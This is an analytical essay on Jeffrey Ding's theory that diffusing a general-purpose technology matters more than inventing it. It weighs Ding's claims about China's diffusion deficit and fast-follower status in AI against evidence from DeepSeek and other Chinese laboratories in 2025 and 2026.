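# Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology diffusion and what DeepSeek shows about Chinese AI

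## Ding's theory: why spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies shift the balance of power between states. He also writes ChinAI, a newsletter on China's AI industry. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains on its rivals mainly by getting a fundamental technology into use across its whole economy, and that which country invented it matters much less. Ding applied this argument to AI and judged China weaker than its research output suggests.

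In January 2025 the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. If Ding is right, this did not show that China had caught up, as many observers thought, because one laboratory can build a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) while other laboratories lag and most of the country's factories and offices work as before. But DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, which means the company publishes their trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run and adapt them. That removes one obstacle to the wide use that Ding cares about.

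Diffusion is the spread of a technology into productive use across firms, sectors and regions after its invention. A country's innovation capacity is its ability to produce new-to-the-world technology, and its diffusion capacity is its ability to spread new technology through its economy, wherever the technology came from. Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when its diffusion capacity lags its innovation capacity, and a diffusion surplus when the reverse is true. DeepSeek's training of a model was innovation. Suppose a Chinese hospital then buys an all-in-one machine, a server that comes with a model such as DeepSeek already installed, for use on the buyer's premises. The purchase leads to diffusion only if the doctors use the machine in their work.

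The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which can raise productivity in most sectors. Ding gives three marks of such a technology in the summaries on his *Research* page: it keeps improving, people find uses for it almost everywhere, and it becomes more valuable as people invent things to go with it.

### Two accounts of how technology makes a great power

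Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits while its rivals struggle to enter. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summarized the historical pattern as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". In the 1980s, the same reasoning led the US policy establishment to fear that Japan would become the world's foremost economic power because it led in consumer electronics and semiconductors (Wellisz, *Tomorrow’s Electricity*, 2024).

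In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, a 2024 article in International Studies Quarterly, Ding contrasts his mechanism with the leading-sector one. The first difference is timing. If leading sectors drive a country's rise, the largest effect should come soon after the breakthrough, while the new industry is growing fastest. Ding expects the effect to be small at first and to build up over decades, because the technology has to spread to one sector after another.

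The two theories also differ on when a country gets ahead. Leading-sector theorists think it happens early, when a country innovates first and keeps the profits. Ding thinks it happens later, when several advanced countries know about the technology and some put it to use faster than others. Leading-sector theorists also expect a few industries to account for most of the growth, with some spillover to the rest, while Ding expects many sectors to contribute, including mundane ones.

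Historians can check these expectations against the record, and the answer also matters for policy. A government that believes in leading sectors will fund cutting-edge research, train a few outstanding experts and try to stop its best technology from leaking abroad. A government that accepts Ding's account will worry about whether it has enough ordinary engineers.

### From engineers to national productivity

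Engineers matter because a general-purpose technology is rarely ready for a given industry to use. They have to adapt it separately to work such as making shoes or milling flour. When factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained rather little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

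That work requires large numbers of competent people who share a common body of knowledge, not just a few brilliant inventors. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education and training institutions that widen the pool of engineers able to apply a general-purpose technology. He explained the idea further in his reply to five scholars' responses to the book, published in the journal Asia Policy in October 2025 (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*). He wrote that the form of these institutions has changed a good deal, from mechanics' institutes with night lectures in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third, but that their function is still to broaden engineering knowledge and make it systematic.

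In Ding's theory, an invention leads to national power through several steps. An inventor, possibly abroad, produces the basic technology. Schools, universities and technical associations develop ways to teach many people how to use it. Those people take jobs across the economy, adapt the technology to local tasks, and invent the complementary tools and working methods that make it profitable. Productivity rises in one sector after another, and after some decades the combined gains show up in national figures. A country that goes through this process faster than its rivals pulls ahead of them.

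Ding uses "ahead" to mean a lasting lead in productivity among states with large, efficient economies. Switzerland's economy is efficient but too small to make it a great power.

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's main evidence is historical. His book relies on three cases that were already in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021). For each case, he asks which mechanism fits the timing, the phase of advantage and the breadth of growth.

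In his thesis, Ding argues that during the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840, Britain gained more by spreading iron through other industries than from monopoly profits in textiles. The usual account of Britain's rise centres on cotton and famous inventors. Ding's first piece of evidence against it, as FAI recounts, is that industrial output and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) began to climb steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame, so early profits from cotton cannot explain much of Britain's lead. Britain also had institutions that trained mechanics in large numbers. Drezner stresses trade associations, which supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. On Ding's account, this is how Britain got ahead of France and the Netherlands.

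The delay is good evidence against a quick payoff from leading sectors, but weaker evidence for Ding's own mechanism, because a slow rise could have many causes.

Between 1870 and 1914 the United States overtook Britain. A theory based on leading sectors would favor Germany in this period, because it had the star chemists and dominated the chemical industry. Ding instead emphasizes the American practice of building products from interchangeable parts with specialized machine tools. He connects the productivity surge of the late nineteenth century to the spread of these methods from one branch of manufacturing to another. Even in chemistry, Wei and Solingen note, he credits the United States with an advantage from scaling up basic processes across many industries. American institutions also did better at training average mechanical engineers. Germany overtook Britain too, as Ding says, which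 complicates the case, but its strength in chemistry did not give it the lead in productivity across the whole economy.

Japan is the most useful of the three cases because the two theories predict different outcomes for it. From 1960 to 1990, Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's, and it came to dominate the production of important computing and communications hardware. According to leading-sector theory, Japan should then have become the economic leader, but its catch-up in productivity and GDP per head stalled in the 1990s. Ding shows that America widened its lead in computerization over the same years. American firms adopted computers across the economy, whereas in Japan, in Seow's summary of the argument, computerization never changed services deeply enough. Ding attributes the difference to America's much wider base of software engineers and computer scientists.

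In a separate article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding adds a fourth historical example, examining the early postwar Soviet Union alongside the United States of the second industrial revolution. He uses the two cases to show that a rising power's capacity to diffuse technology is a better guide to its long-term growth than its capacity to innovate.

### The test across countries

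Because there are few great powers, the book adds a statistical chapter that the thesis did not have. Ding takes a broad sample of countries, well beyond the great powers, and tests whether skill infrastructure in software engineering goes together with computerization, or how widely a country uses computers. He finds that countries that train software engineers more broadly tend to use computers more widely. Wei and Solingen regard this as a check on whether the theory generalizes beyond the historical cases. Drezner, who is hard on the book elsewhere, accepts that the quantitative evidence strengthens its argument.

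This supports the link from skills to diffusion. It does not address the later link from diffusion to national power, so the evidence for that has to come from the three cases. An association of this kind also cannot easily show the direction of causation, because a country full of computers will need more programmers and will probably train them.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows why adoption can outweigh quality. The numbers here are made up. Country A has a slightly worse version of a technology, which raises output by 20% in any firm that uses it, and 30% of its firms do. Country B has the better version, worth 25% to each user, but only 10% of its firms have adopted it. If all firms are the same size, the national gain is the share of firms that adopt multiplied by the gain per adopter:

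- Country A: 0.30 × 20% = 6%
- Country B: 0.10 × 25% = 2.5%

Country A gains more than twice as much from the inferior technology. This result depends on the quality gap being small compared with the adoption gap. Because A has three times as many adopters, B's version would have to be worth three times as much per firm as A's, or 60%, for the two countries to gain equally. If the best AI systems soon become several times more valuable than the second best, the example will probably not favour A.

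Firm size matters as well. If the 10% of firms that adopt the technology in country B produce 40% of its output, B's gain is 0.40 × 25%, or 10%, and B gains more than A. The comparison also assumes that country A can get the technology. A leading-sector theorist will say that the whole point of being first is to keep others from getting it, or to make them pay heavily for it. Ding's argument works best for technologies that cross borders easily, and his historical cases suggest that the major ones usually have.

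### What the critics dispute

Ding studies only three industrial revolutions, and the countries in them differed in many ways besides their engineers. In each case he tests two rival explanations: that foreign threats push states to master new technology, and that success depends on a country's type of capitalism. But other explanations remain, and David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, proposes two for Japan.

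The simpler one is population. Kang argues that Japan had about a third as many people as the United States, so it would have needed three times the American GDP per head to match total American GDP, which nobody expected. Japan was not going to overtake the United States, whatever happened with computers. By the same reasoning, China has four times the American population and needs only a quarter of American GDP per head to match the total.

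Ding replies that Japan's population was about half of America's, which is correct, and that Kang is measuring the wrong thing. He argues that power depends on both size and efficiency, and that a state with a large population must also spend heavily on welfare and domestic security. He adds that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its GDP per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP at 71%. But these two figures cannot use the same measure, because a country with half the people and 85% of the income per head has an economy about 43% as large. The 71% presumably reflects the strong yen of those years. By the 43% figure, Japan was much further from overtaking the United States, and Kang's objection keeps a good part of its force. The Japanese case still shows that dominance in leading sectors was not enough, but it shows less clearly that poor diffusion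 held Japan back.

Kang's other possible explanation is complacency. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, which he blames on an unwillingness to reform. Ding doesn't address this in his reply. He could have argued that slow diffusion is part of stagnation, but that would leave open whether weak training or a broader resistance to change caused both.

Wei and Solingen ask how one could recognize effective skill infrastructure without first looking at which country succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify exactly which arrangements work. This is a serious gap, because if an institution counts as good skill infrastructure only because the technology spread, then skill infrastructure cannot explain the spread. Mechanics' institutes multiplied in Britain only from the 1820s, which fits Ding's picture of a late surge but fits equally well with schools opening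 to meet existing demand. The statistical chapter helps somewhat, because it treats training and computer use separately.

Drezner asks why some states build such institutions while others don't, and calls the book "devoid of politics". Ding accepts that the question needs more work. He suggests that diffusion may have weak political backing because its benefits are spread thinly over many groups, whereas support for a leading sector helps a few well-organized winners. Decentralized systems of science and education may cope better with this, since they can respond more quickly to changing demand for engineers.

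Invention and diffusion are distinct, but they are not independent. Ding's thesis lists iron and steam power as both candidate leading sectors and candidate general-purpose technologies, so the theories often differ on how a technology mattered rather than which one did. By Ding's own definition, a general-purpose technology also improves as it spreads, because its users make further inventions. A country that diffuses technology well is therefore always innovating, though not at the frontier. Wei and Solingen consider whether an early monopoly makes wide diffusion more likely, but they think Japan is evidence against this because it had the early lead without the diffusion. They are less satisfied with Ding's focus on domestic institutions. If a country depends on foreign platforms or suppliers, outsiders may control how far a technology can spread there.

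Finally, Drezner complains that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have made progress on this. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many classes of technology appear among the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary. Ding also cites a study of job postings in which machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain did.

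The long delay is a harder problem. If the gains take decades, a power transition is under way long before it shows up in productivity figures, and two years of evidence about DeepSeek can at most show whether adoption has started well. Even that requires deciding what to count. Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, asks what qualifies as successful uptake and by whose metrics, and warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in practice and easily overstated. The same adoption statistic can include firms that have bought an AI system, firms whose staff use it every day, and firms that have become more productive because of it.

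## What Ding concluded about China before DeepSeek

By the end of 2024, Ding thought that China had a diffusion deficit because its firms were slow to put new technology to use. He also thought that Chinese laboratories were following American ones in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A strong Chinese model is evidence against only the second judgment, though the two are easy to confuse because both make China look weaker.

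### The diffusion deficit in numbers

Ding argued for the deficit in a 2023 article and summarized the main calculation for a congressional commission in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023). He used the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, ranks countries on many indicators of science, technology and business. Ding sorted the indicators into two groups. The first concerns the production of new technology and includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The second is associated with the spread of technology and includes how closely businesses and universities work together. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

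| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China nearly matched the United States on innovation but ranked about twenty places lower on diffusion. WIPO (2020) ranked it third for both its top firms' research spending and its top universities. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Ding said that weak links between universities and industry and businesses' low adoption of information and communications technology held back China's diffusion score.

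By this calculation, the United States also has a diffusion deficit, though less than half as large as China's. One reason may be that the innovation indicators favour big countries. For example, one indicator rates a country's three best universities, and a large population makes it easier to have a few outstanding institutions. Most diffusion indicators are closer to averages, which a larger population doesn't raise.

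Ding also looked directly at how much Chinese businesses used digital technology. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, ranked China 83rd in the world for access to and use of such technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 the average cloud adoption rate among American firms was over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, a 2024 essay, Ding added that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started using data-based predictions to improve their business. He blamed the government for part of the lag in cloud computing. Its censorship and its rules on where firms may store data made foreign cloud services hard for small businesses to use, while large state-owned enterprises hesitated to move their data to the cloud because of security concerns.

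Ding pointed to the Soviet Union to show how a strong record in innovation can mislead observers. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. But in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding cites a comparison of nine technological fields in which the Soviet Union was best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. Its productivity growth was slowing by the 1970s. Conversely, observers could have underestimated the United States in the late nineteenth century because its scientific record was modest.

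Ding also cites a study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos because two countries are too few to establish a general rule. She found that measures of how widely people shared information about new technology, such as the number of books published on it, tracked later productivity growth better than research spending and patents did.

Ding concluded that China was far from being a science and technology superpower. In 2024 he advised the United States to worry less about China overtaking it and more about China as a "peaking power", a country that may become more aggressive as its long boom ends. He limited the argument to economic growth, and told the commission that innovation may deserve more weight in assessing military power, prestige or control of supply chains.

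### Who can train ordinary AI engineers

In a December 2024 podcast interview, the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, Ding recalled concluding in his book that the United States is very well positioned to compete with China in AI. His main reason is skill infrastructure, which he measured by counting the universities in each country that could train an average AI engineer. He deliberately set a low bar, including any university where at least one researcher had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities met this standard, compared with only 29 in China. Beyond Tsinghua and Peking University, China has few universities that do.

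Ding measured links between universities and industry by counting AI papers with at least one author from each. The United States produced more than twice as many of these papers as China between 2015 and 2019. China's state news agency reached a similar conclusion in 2019, listing the lack of technical exchange between universities and companies among five main weaknesses in the country's AI workforce.

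Ding also thinks the Chinese government has the wrong priorities. It meets its targets for research spending much more reliably than its targets for education. In 2018 it spent a smaller share of GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa did, but a far larger share on research. Officials did approve a new university major in AI that year, and universities across the country quickly introduced it. Ding told the commission in 2023 that it was too early to judge the results. By December 2024 he was citing the major as an example of a top-down approach poorly suited to a fast-changing technology, whereas American universities could each decide how to teach AI.

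Ding's count of universities is a questionable measure of diffusion capacity because it is based on publishing research at a leading conference, which is a sign of innovation capacity. The count also doesn't account for how many students each university teaches. And it fits poorly with Ding's own example of the kind of worker who matters. In an interview with The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy, he described Yuan Wenkai, who went to an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and became an expert in managing automated warehouses for a logistics company that Alibaba controls. A school like that would almost certainly not qualify for Ding's count, so China could have thousands of them without improving its score.

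The joint papers have a similar weakness, because a company can use AI well without publishing anything. Both measures show that American AI research had a much broader base around 2020. They are weaker evidence of how many people could install an AI system in a factory and keep it running.

### The claim that China was a fast follower

Ding based his claim about language models on a separate review, with Jenny Xiao, of 26 models that Chinese laboratories built between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, and Chinese laboratories took about one and a half to two years to match it on various tests. Ding also found no Chinese equivalent of InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a model more helpful and less toxic. He thought that method, more than greater size, explained the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

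Ding and Xiao then wrote *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) in Foreign Affairs with Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Its central claim was that China "trails years, not months, behind its international competitors" in large language models, and Ding quoted this to the Senate intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). According to the essay, China trailed because its laboratories relied on Western ones to open up new lines of research, had less high-quality text in Chinese to train on, and had to prevent their models from producing politically sensitive output.

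Chinese models also depended on foreign chips. Ding and his co-authors found 17 Chinese models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three on Chinese chips. In the Asterisk interview, Ding added a commercial reason: the best Chinese laboratories had to meet financial targets, while OpenAI and DeepMind had more freedom to experiment.

His position had softened by the end of 2024. In the essay on the implementation gap, he acknowledged that some Chinese models beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. In the December interview, he still used the phrase "very much a fast follower" to explain the Foreign Affairs essay, but he said the shortage of training data had eased because laboratories now trained on English as well as Chinese. He also said China was getting close to the United States on many indicators of innovation, including language-model benchmarks,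 and was possibly ahead on some. It is unclear whether he still thought the gap was a matter of years.

The diffusion deficit does not depend on the answer. If Chinese laboratories improve while Chinese firms adopt technology no faster than before, the deficit grows. Someone who believed in the deficit should have been less surprised by DeepSeek than someone who believed only that China was years behind.

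In Ding's theory, faster adoption can also make up for slightly older models. This would change if AI turned out unlike earlier general-purpose technologies. Ding said in December 2024 that his critics in the national security community expect AI systems to help build better AI systems, so that a small lead could quickly become a decisive one. In that case, the fast-follower claim would matter more than the diffusion deficit. Ding expected deployment to be messier and to take several decades, but he did not claim the critics were definitely wrong.

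In 2023 Ding observed that open-source methods speed up diffusion and that Chinese companies did not yet have access to them. In 2024, citing a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, he described three problems Chinese firms had with language models: the models performed poorly on specialized industrial tasks, they were expensive to adapt and run, and buyers had no good way to compare them. A cheap open-weight model helps with the cost but does less to solve the other two problems, and firms still need skilled people to adapt it.

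### Old data and awkward successes

Ding's figures were already old when he used them. The telecommunication ranking comes from a 2017 report, the cloud figures are from 2018, and the most recent comparison, the count of universities, stops in 2021. He used the 2017 ranking and the university count again when he restated his case in September 2024. All these figures predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so none measures how widely firms use language models.

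Ding cited a 2024 survey on the use of generative AI in six countries, not including China. In it, 7% of Americans and 1% of Japanese said they used ChatGPT every day. He used the survey to make the fair point that slow adoption was not only a Chinese problem. But he had only indirect evidence from older technologies for the most important comparison, between Chinese and American firms' use of AI.

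One of those older technologies, industrial robots, had already become a weaker example for Ding's argument. He had repeatedly listed robots among the things that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, relying on Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020. *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), published by the International Federation of Robotics in November 2024, ranked China third in the world for 2023, behind South Korea and Singapore. China had 470 robots per 10,000 factory employees, compared with 429 in fourth-placed Germany, according to heise online's *Industrial robot density reaches record level, China overtakes Germany*. The United States ranked lower still. Robots are only one item on Ding's list, and a high average can hide factories that have none. Still, Ding had said China would struggle with this kind of technology because it requires skilled staff and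 gradual experience, and China's position had changed within a few years.

Ding also explains China's successes with mobile payments, high-speed rail and electric cars, which look like counterexamples. He says mobile payments spread fast because China had no established credit card system to displace and consumers needed no special skills to use them. High-speed rail spread because the government could order it and pay for it. Electric cars, he says, are an impressive industry with a single use, transport, much like Japanese consumer electronics in the 1980s.

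Ding's explanations for China's successes aren't ad hoc, because they share a test that can be applied in advance. The test is whether a technology spreads only if many separate firms spend their own money on it and find skilled people to adapt it. This is true of cloud computing and industrial software but not of mobile payments.

The skill needed to use a language model depends on the task. A clerk who asks a chatbot to draft a letter needs hardly more training than someone paying by phone, but a steelworks that wants a model to help control its furnaces needs engineers. Ding expected AI to follow the pattern of cloud computing. In December 2024, however, he acknowledged that using AI might come to depend less on engineering and more on communicating well with the system. If so, his comparison of universities would be less useful for predicting who will adopt AI faster.

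Another, simpler explanation for the deficit is national income. Ding told The Wire China that richer countries generally adopt technology sooner because their firms have more money to spend on it. China's diffusion rank in the forties may therefore be fairly normal for a middle-income country, and its strength in innovation may be what is unusual. If so, the deficit would still be real, but it should shrink as China gets richer, even if its universities do not change.

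### What would count against each claim

Ding did not publish a list of results that would change his mind. His own measures suggest these:

- The claim that China is a fast follower fails if several Chinese laboratories regularly match new American frontier models within a few months. For GPT-3 the delay was one and a half to two years. A single laboratory that does so weakens the claim without overturning it for the country.
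- The same claim also suffers if a Chinese laboratory invents a method as important as InstructGPT and American laboratories adopt it.
- The diffusion deficit is in doubt if Chinese firms in many sectors, including small firms and those in poorer provinces, use AI in their regular work about as much as American firms do. Purchases, trials and consumer downloads are not enough, since Ding distinguishes casual experiments from serious adoption.
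- It is also in doubt if Chinese firms catch up in cloud computing and industrial software, the older technologies on which Ding based his forecast.
- The American advantage in skill infrastructure is shrinking if China approaches the United States in the number of universities that pass Ding's test and in joint papers between universities and companies.
- Ding's explanation itself is in trouble if Chinese firms come to use AI widely and productively without a broader supply of engineers.

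## Is DeepSeek typical of Chinese AI laboratories? The evidence from 2025 and 2026

According to Ding, Chinese laboratories took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. In January 2025, DeepSeek matched o1, OpenAI's first model that reasons at length before it answers, about four months after OpenAI released an early version. The claim that China was years behind no longer held for DeepSeek, but it could still hold for the country as a whole if DeepSeek was unlike other Chinese laboratories.

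### What V3 and R1 achieved

DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3, a general language model it released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves computing power. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* rated V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general model, at a small fraction of the price.

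DeepSeek wrote in its technical report that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

This figure is only what DeepSeek would have paid to rent the chips for the final training run, though many people took it as the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the purchase of the chips, and R1's additional training. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run would have taken about 57 days if they all ran continuously. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $61 million to buy.

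To train R1, DeepSeek gave V3's base version problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek adjusted it so that the better ones became more likely. An early version that received only this training improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started R1's training with a small set of readable examples and added further rounds. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1.

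The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, pointed out in January 2025 that DeepSeek had finished a first version of R1 a couple of months after OpenAI's release and had used far less computing power than American companies. By 27 January, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value that day.

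R1 is better evidence that DeepSeek could follow quickly than that it could lead. OpenAI had already shown that long reasoning worked but kept its method secret. DeepSeek found a method that worked and published it. That was a real contribution, but it does not make R1 a clear Chinese counterpart to InstructGPT.

### The first argument over export controls

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and some observers thought DeepSeek had shown that the restrictions were useless. Heim and Huang argued in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* that this conclusion was premature because effective restrictions had begun only in October 2023. Until then, Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China.

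Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, went further in his January 2025 essay *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, arguing that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important. He estimated that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. He thought R1 had followed o1 so quickly because training models to reason was new and still cheap, so several companies could briefly do it well. He expected access to chips to separate them again once companies spent heavily on this training.

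In a rebuttal he quotes in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding objected to Amodei's assumption that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive within one or two years. He wrote that people in AI governance had been predicting this since 2017, and that such AI was "always two years away from being two years away".

Whether the controls do more good than harm depends partly on how soon AI has a major impact. If the next two years are decisive, slowing China during those years may be enough. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry and to arrange its supply chains so that future controls have less effect. Ding argues that these drawbacks matter more, and the benefits less, if AI takes at least a decade to have a major impact.

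### The case that DeepSeek was an outlier

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund's engineers already knew how to get the most out of their hardware, and its profits paid for the research. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview with the technology investor Kevin Xu, discusses both advantages. In 2023, Ding had blamed financial targets for holding back the best Chinese laboratories, so DeepSeek's freedom from such targets fits his explanation well.

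Liang also chose to have DeepSeek design new model structures of its own. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese laboratories instead built their models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. In a 2024 interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), Liang complained that Chinese companies were used to leaving innovation to others and making money from applications.

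DeepSeek's working habits are also unusual for a Chinese technology company. Its researchers rarely work overtime and spend at least half their time on projects they choose, according to leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting analysed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang was trying to win over investors, so he had a reason to make the company sound attractive.

More than half of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers had never held an affiliation outside China, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). Most of those who trained in the United States returned to China. This is good evidence that China can produce frontier researchers at home, but Ding had not denied that. His doubts were about the much larger group of ordinary engineers.

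### How the other laboratories caught up

Other Chinese companies reached DeepSeek's level within about fifteen months, so neither hedge-fund money nor a relaxed office can have been essential, though they may explain why DeepSeek got there first. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *DeepSeek Moment One Year Later* (March 2026) described a broad surge of models from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai).

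DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in late April. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, who supports tighter export controls, judged that V4 was probably the strongest Chinese model, though only by a small margin. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did about as well on most public benchmarks, and both were cheaper than the larger version of V4. By then, the differences among the best Chinese laboratories were much smaller than the gap between China and the United States.

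DeepSeek had lost its lead over its Chinese competitors before V4, according to ChinaTalk, which blames Liang for concentrating on research without building a business that made money or partnering with a large Chinese cloud company. Between the releases of V3 and V4, ByteDance's Doubao became the most-downloaded chatbot in China.

DeepSeek probably helped its rivals catch up. It published its models and methods, and ChinaTalk found that other laboratories also copied its flat hierarchy and its emphasis on young researchers. Important staff left for Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, taking their knowledge with them. AI Proem's *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* even describes the country's models as a kind of shared research layer.

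So the rivals' success shows that a breakthrough at one Chinese laboratory can spread quickly to others, but it is not evidence that every Chinese laboratory could have made the breakthrough alone. This spread is a kind of diffusion, but it took place among companies full of AI experts, where diffusion should be easiest according to Ding's theory.

Meanwhile, DeepSeek became more like an ordinary company. Liang had once avoided outside investors, but in mid-2026 he raised 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) while keeping full voting control. Institutions, including the Chinese government, supplied 30 billion yuan of it (ETO, *Chinese AI undercuts American models*, 2026). The company paused a second round after the minutes of its investor meeting leaked (Cunningham, *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, 2026). By October it was raising at least $12 billion with backing from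 Tencent (Peng, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026).

Open publication may prove less typical of Chinese laboratories than the rest of DeepSeek's approach. In spring 2025, Ding translated a Beijing Cultural Review editorial that contrasted DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach with the path of American tech capital (ChinAI, *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*). A year later, ChinaTalk described Chinese laboratories as moving away from open models because they had found no reliable way to make money from them.

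### V4 and the remaining gap

V4's larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the model can take in a million tokens at once. DeepSeek redesigned the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, to reduce the computation and memory that long inputs require. With a million tokens, the larger version needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory that its predecessor V3.2 did, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*. Ding covered the release in his newsletter and included a table of companies' innovations in attention.

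In its technical report, DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the best models. McGuire noted that by DeepSeek's own account V4 was comparable to American models released about half a year earlier, which roughly agrees with outside estimates of a seven-month American lead. To ChinaTalk's writers, the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted.

| Chinese model | Estimated delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
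| Models from 2020 to 2022 | 18 to 24 months | Ding and Xiao's comparison with GPT-3 |
| V3, December 2024 | 7 to 10 months | Amodei's estimate |
| R1, January 2025 | About 4 months | Release dates of R1 and the early o1 |
| V4, April 2026 | 3 to 7 months | DeepSeek's own estimate and outside ones |

These figures come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The fall from the first row to the others is too large for differences in method to explain. The phrase "years, not months", which Ding and his co-authors used in 2023, was wrong for 2025 and 2026. The evidence that the gap kept closing after V3 is much weaker.

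The Chinese laboratories can still fairly be called fast followers, though they now follow more closely. Even if the delay in months stays the same, the difference in ability can grow. If models improve twice as fast as before, a laboratory that stays seven months behind is missing twice as much progress.

There is also a dispute over how Chinese laboratories keep up. The White House and leading American laboratories accuse Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A laboratory that relied mainly on distillation would struggle to overtake the models it copied. In ChinAI, Ding questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The point about consistency is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation.

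### How chips limit the Chinese laboratories

Liang told investors that a lack of computing power was the only thing keeping China's best laboratories from catching up with their American rivals, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). The shortage affects both training models and running them for customers.

DeepSeek tried to reduce its dependence on Nvidia for both. ChinaTalk, citing the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reports that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training system to Huawei's Ascend chips, and that a training run failed in mid-2025. DeepSeek probably ended up training V4 on Nvidia chips. American officials say these were smuggled chips from the recent Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk describes DeepSeek as limited to older ones. DeepSeek's report on V4 does not name the chips. Liang told investors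 that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Huawei chips can run V4 once it is trained. DeepSeek wrote much of V4's low-level code in a language that engineers can translate for different chips, so the model is less tied to Nvidia's programming system. But when DeepSeek released V4 in April, it warned that it could offer only limited service on the larger version until Huawei delivered more chips later in the year. Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies.

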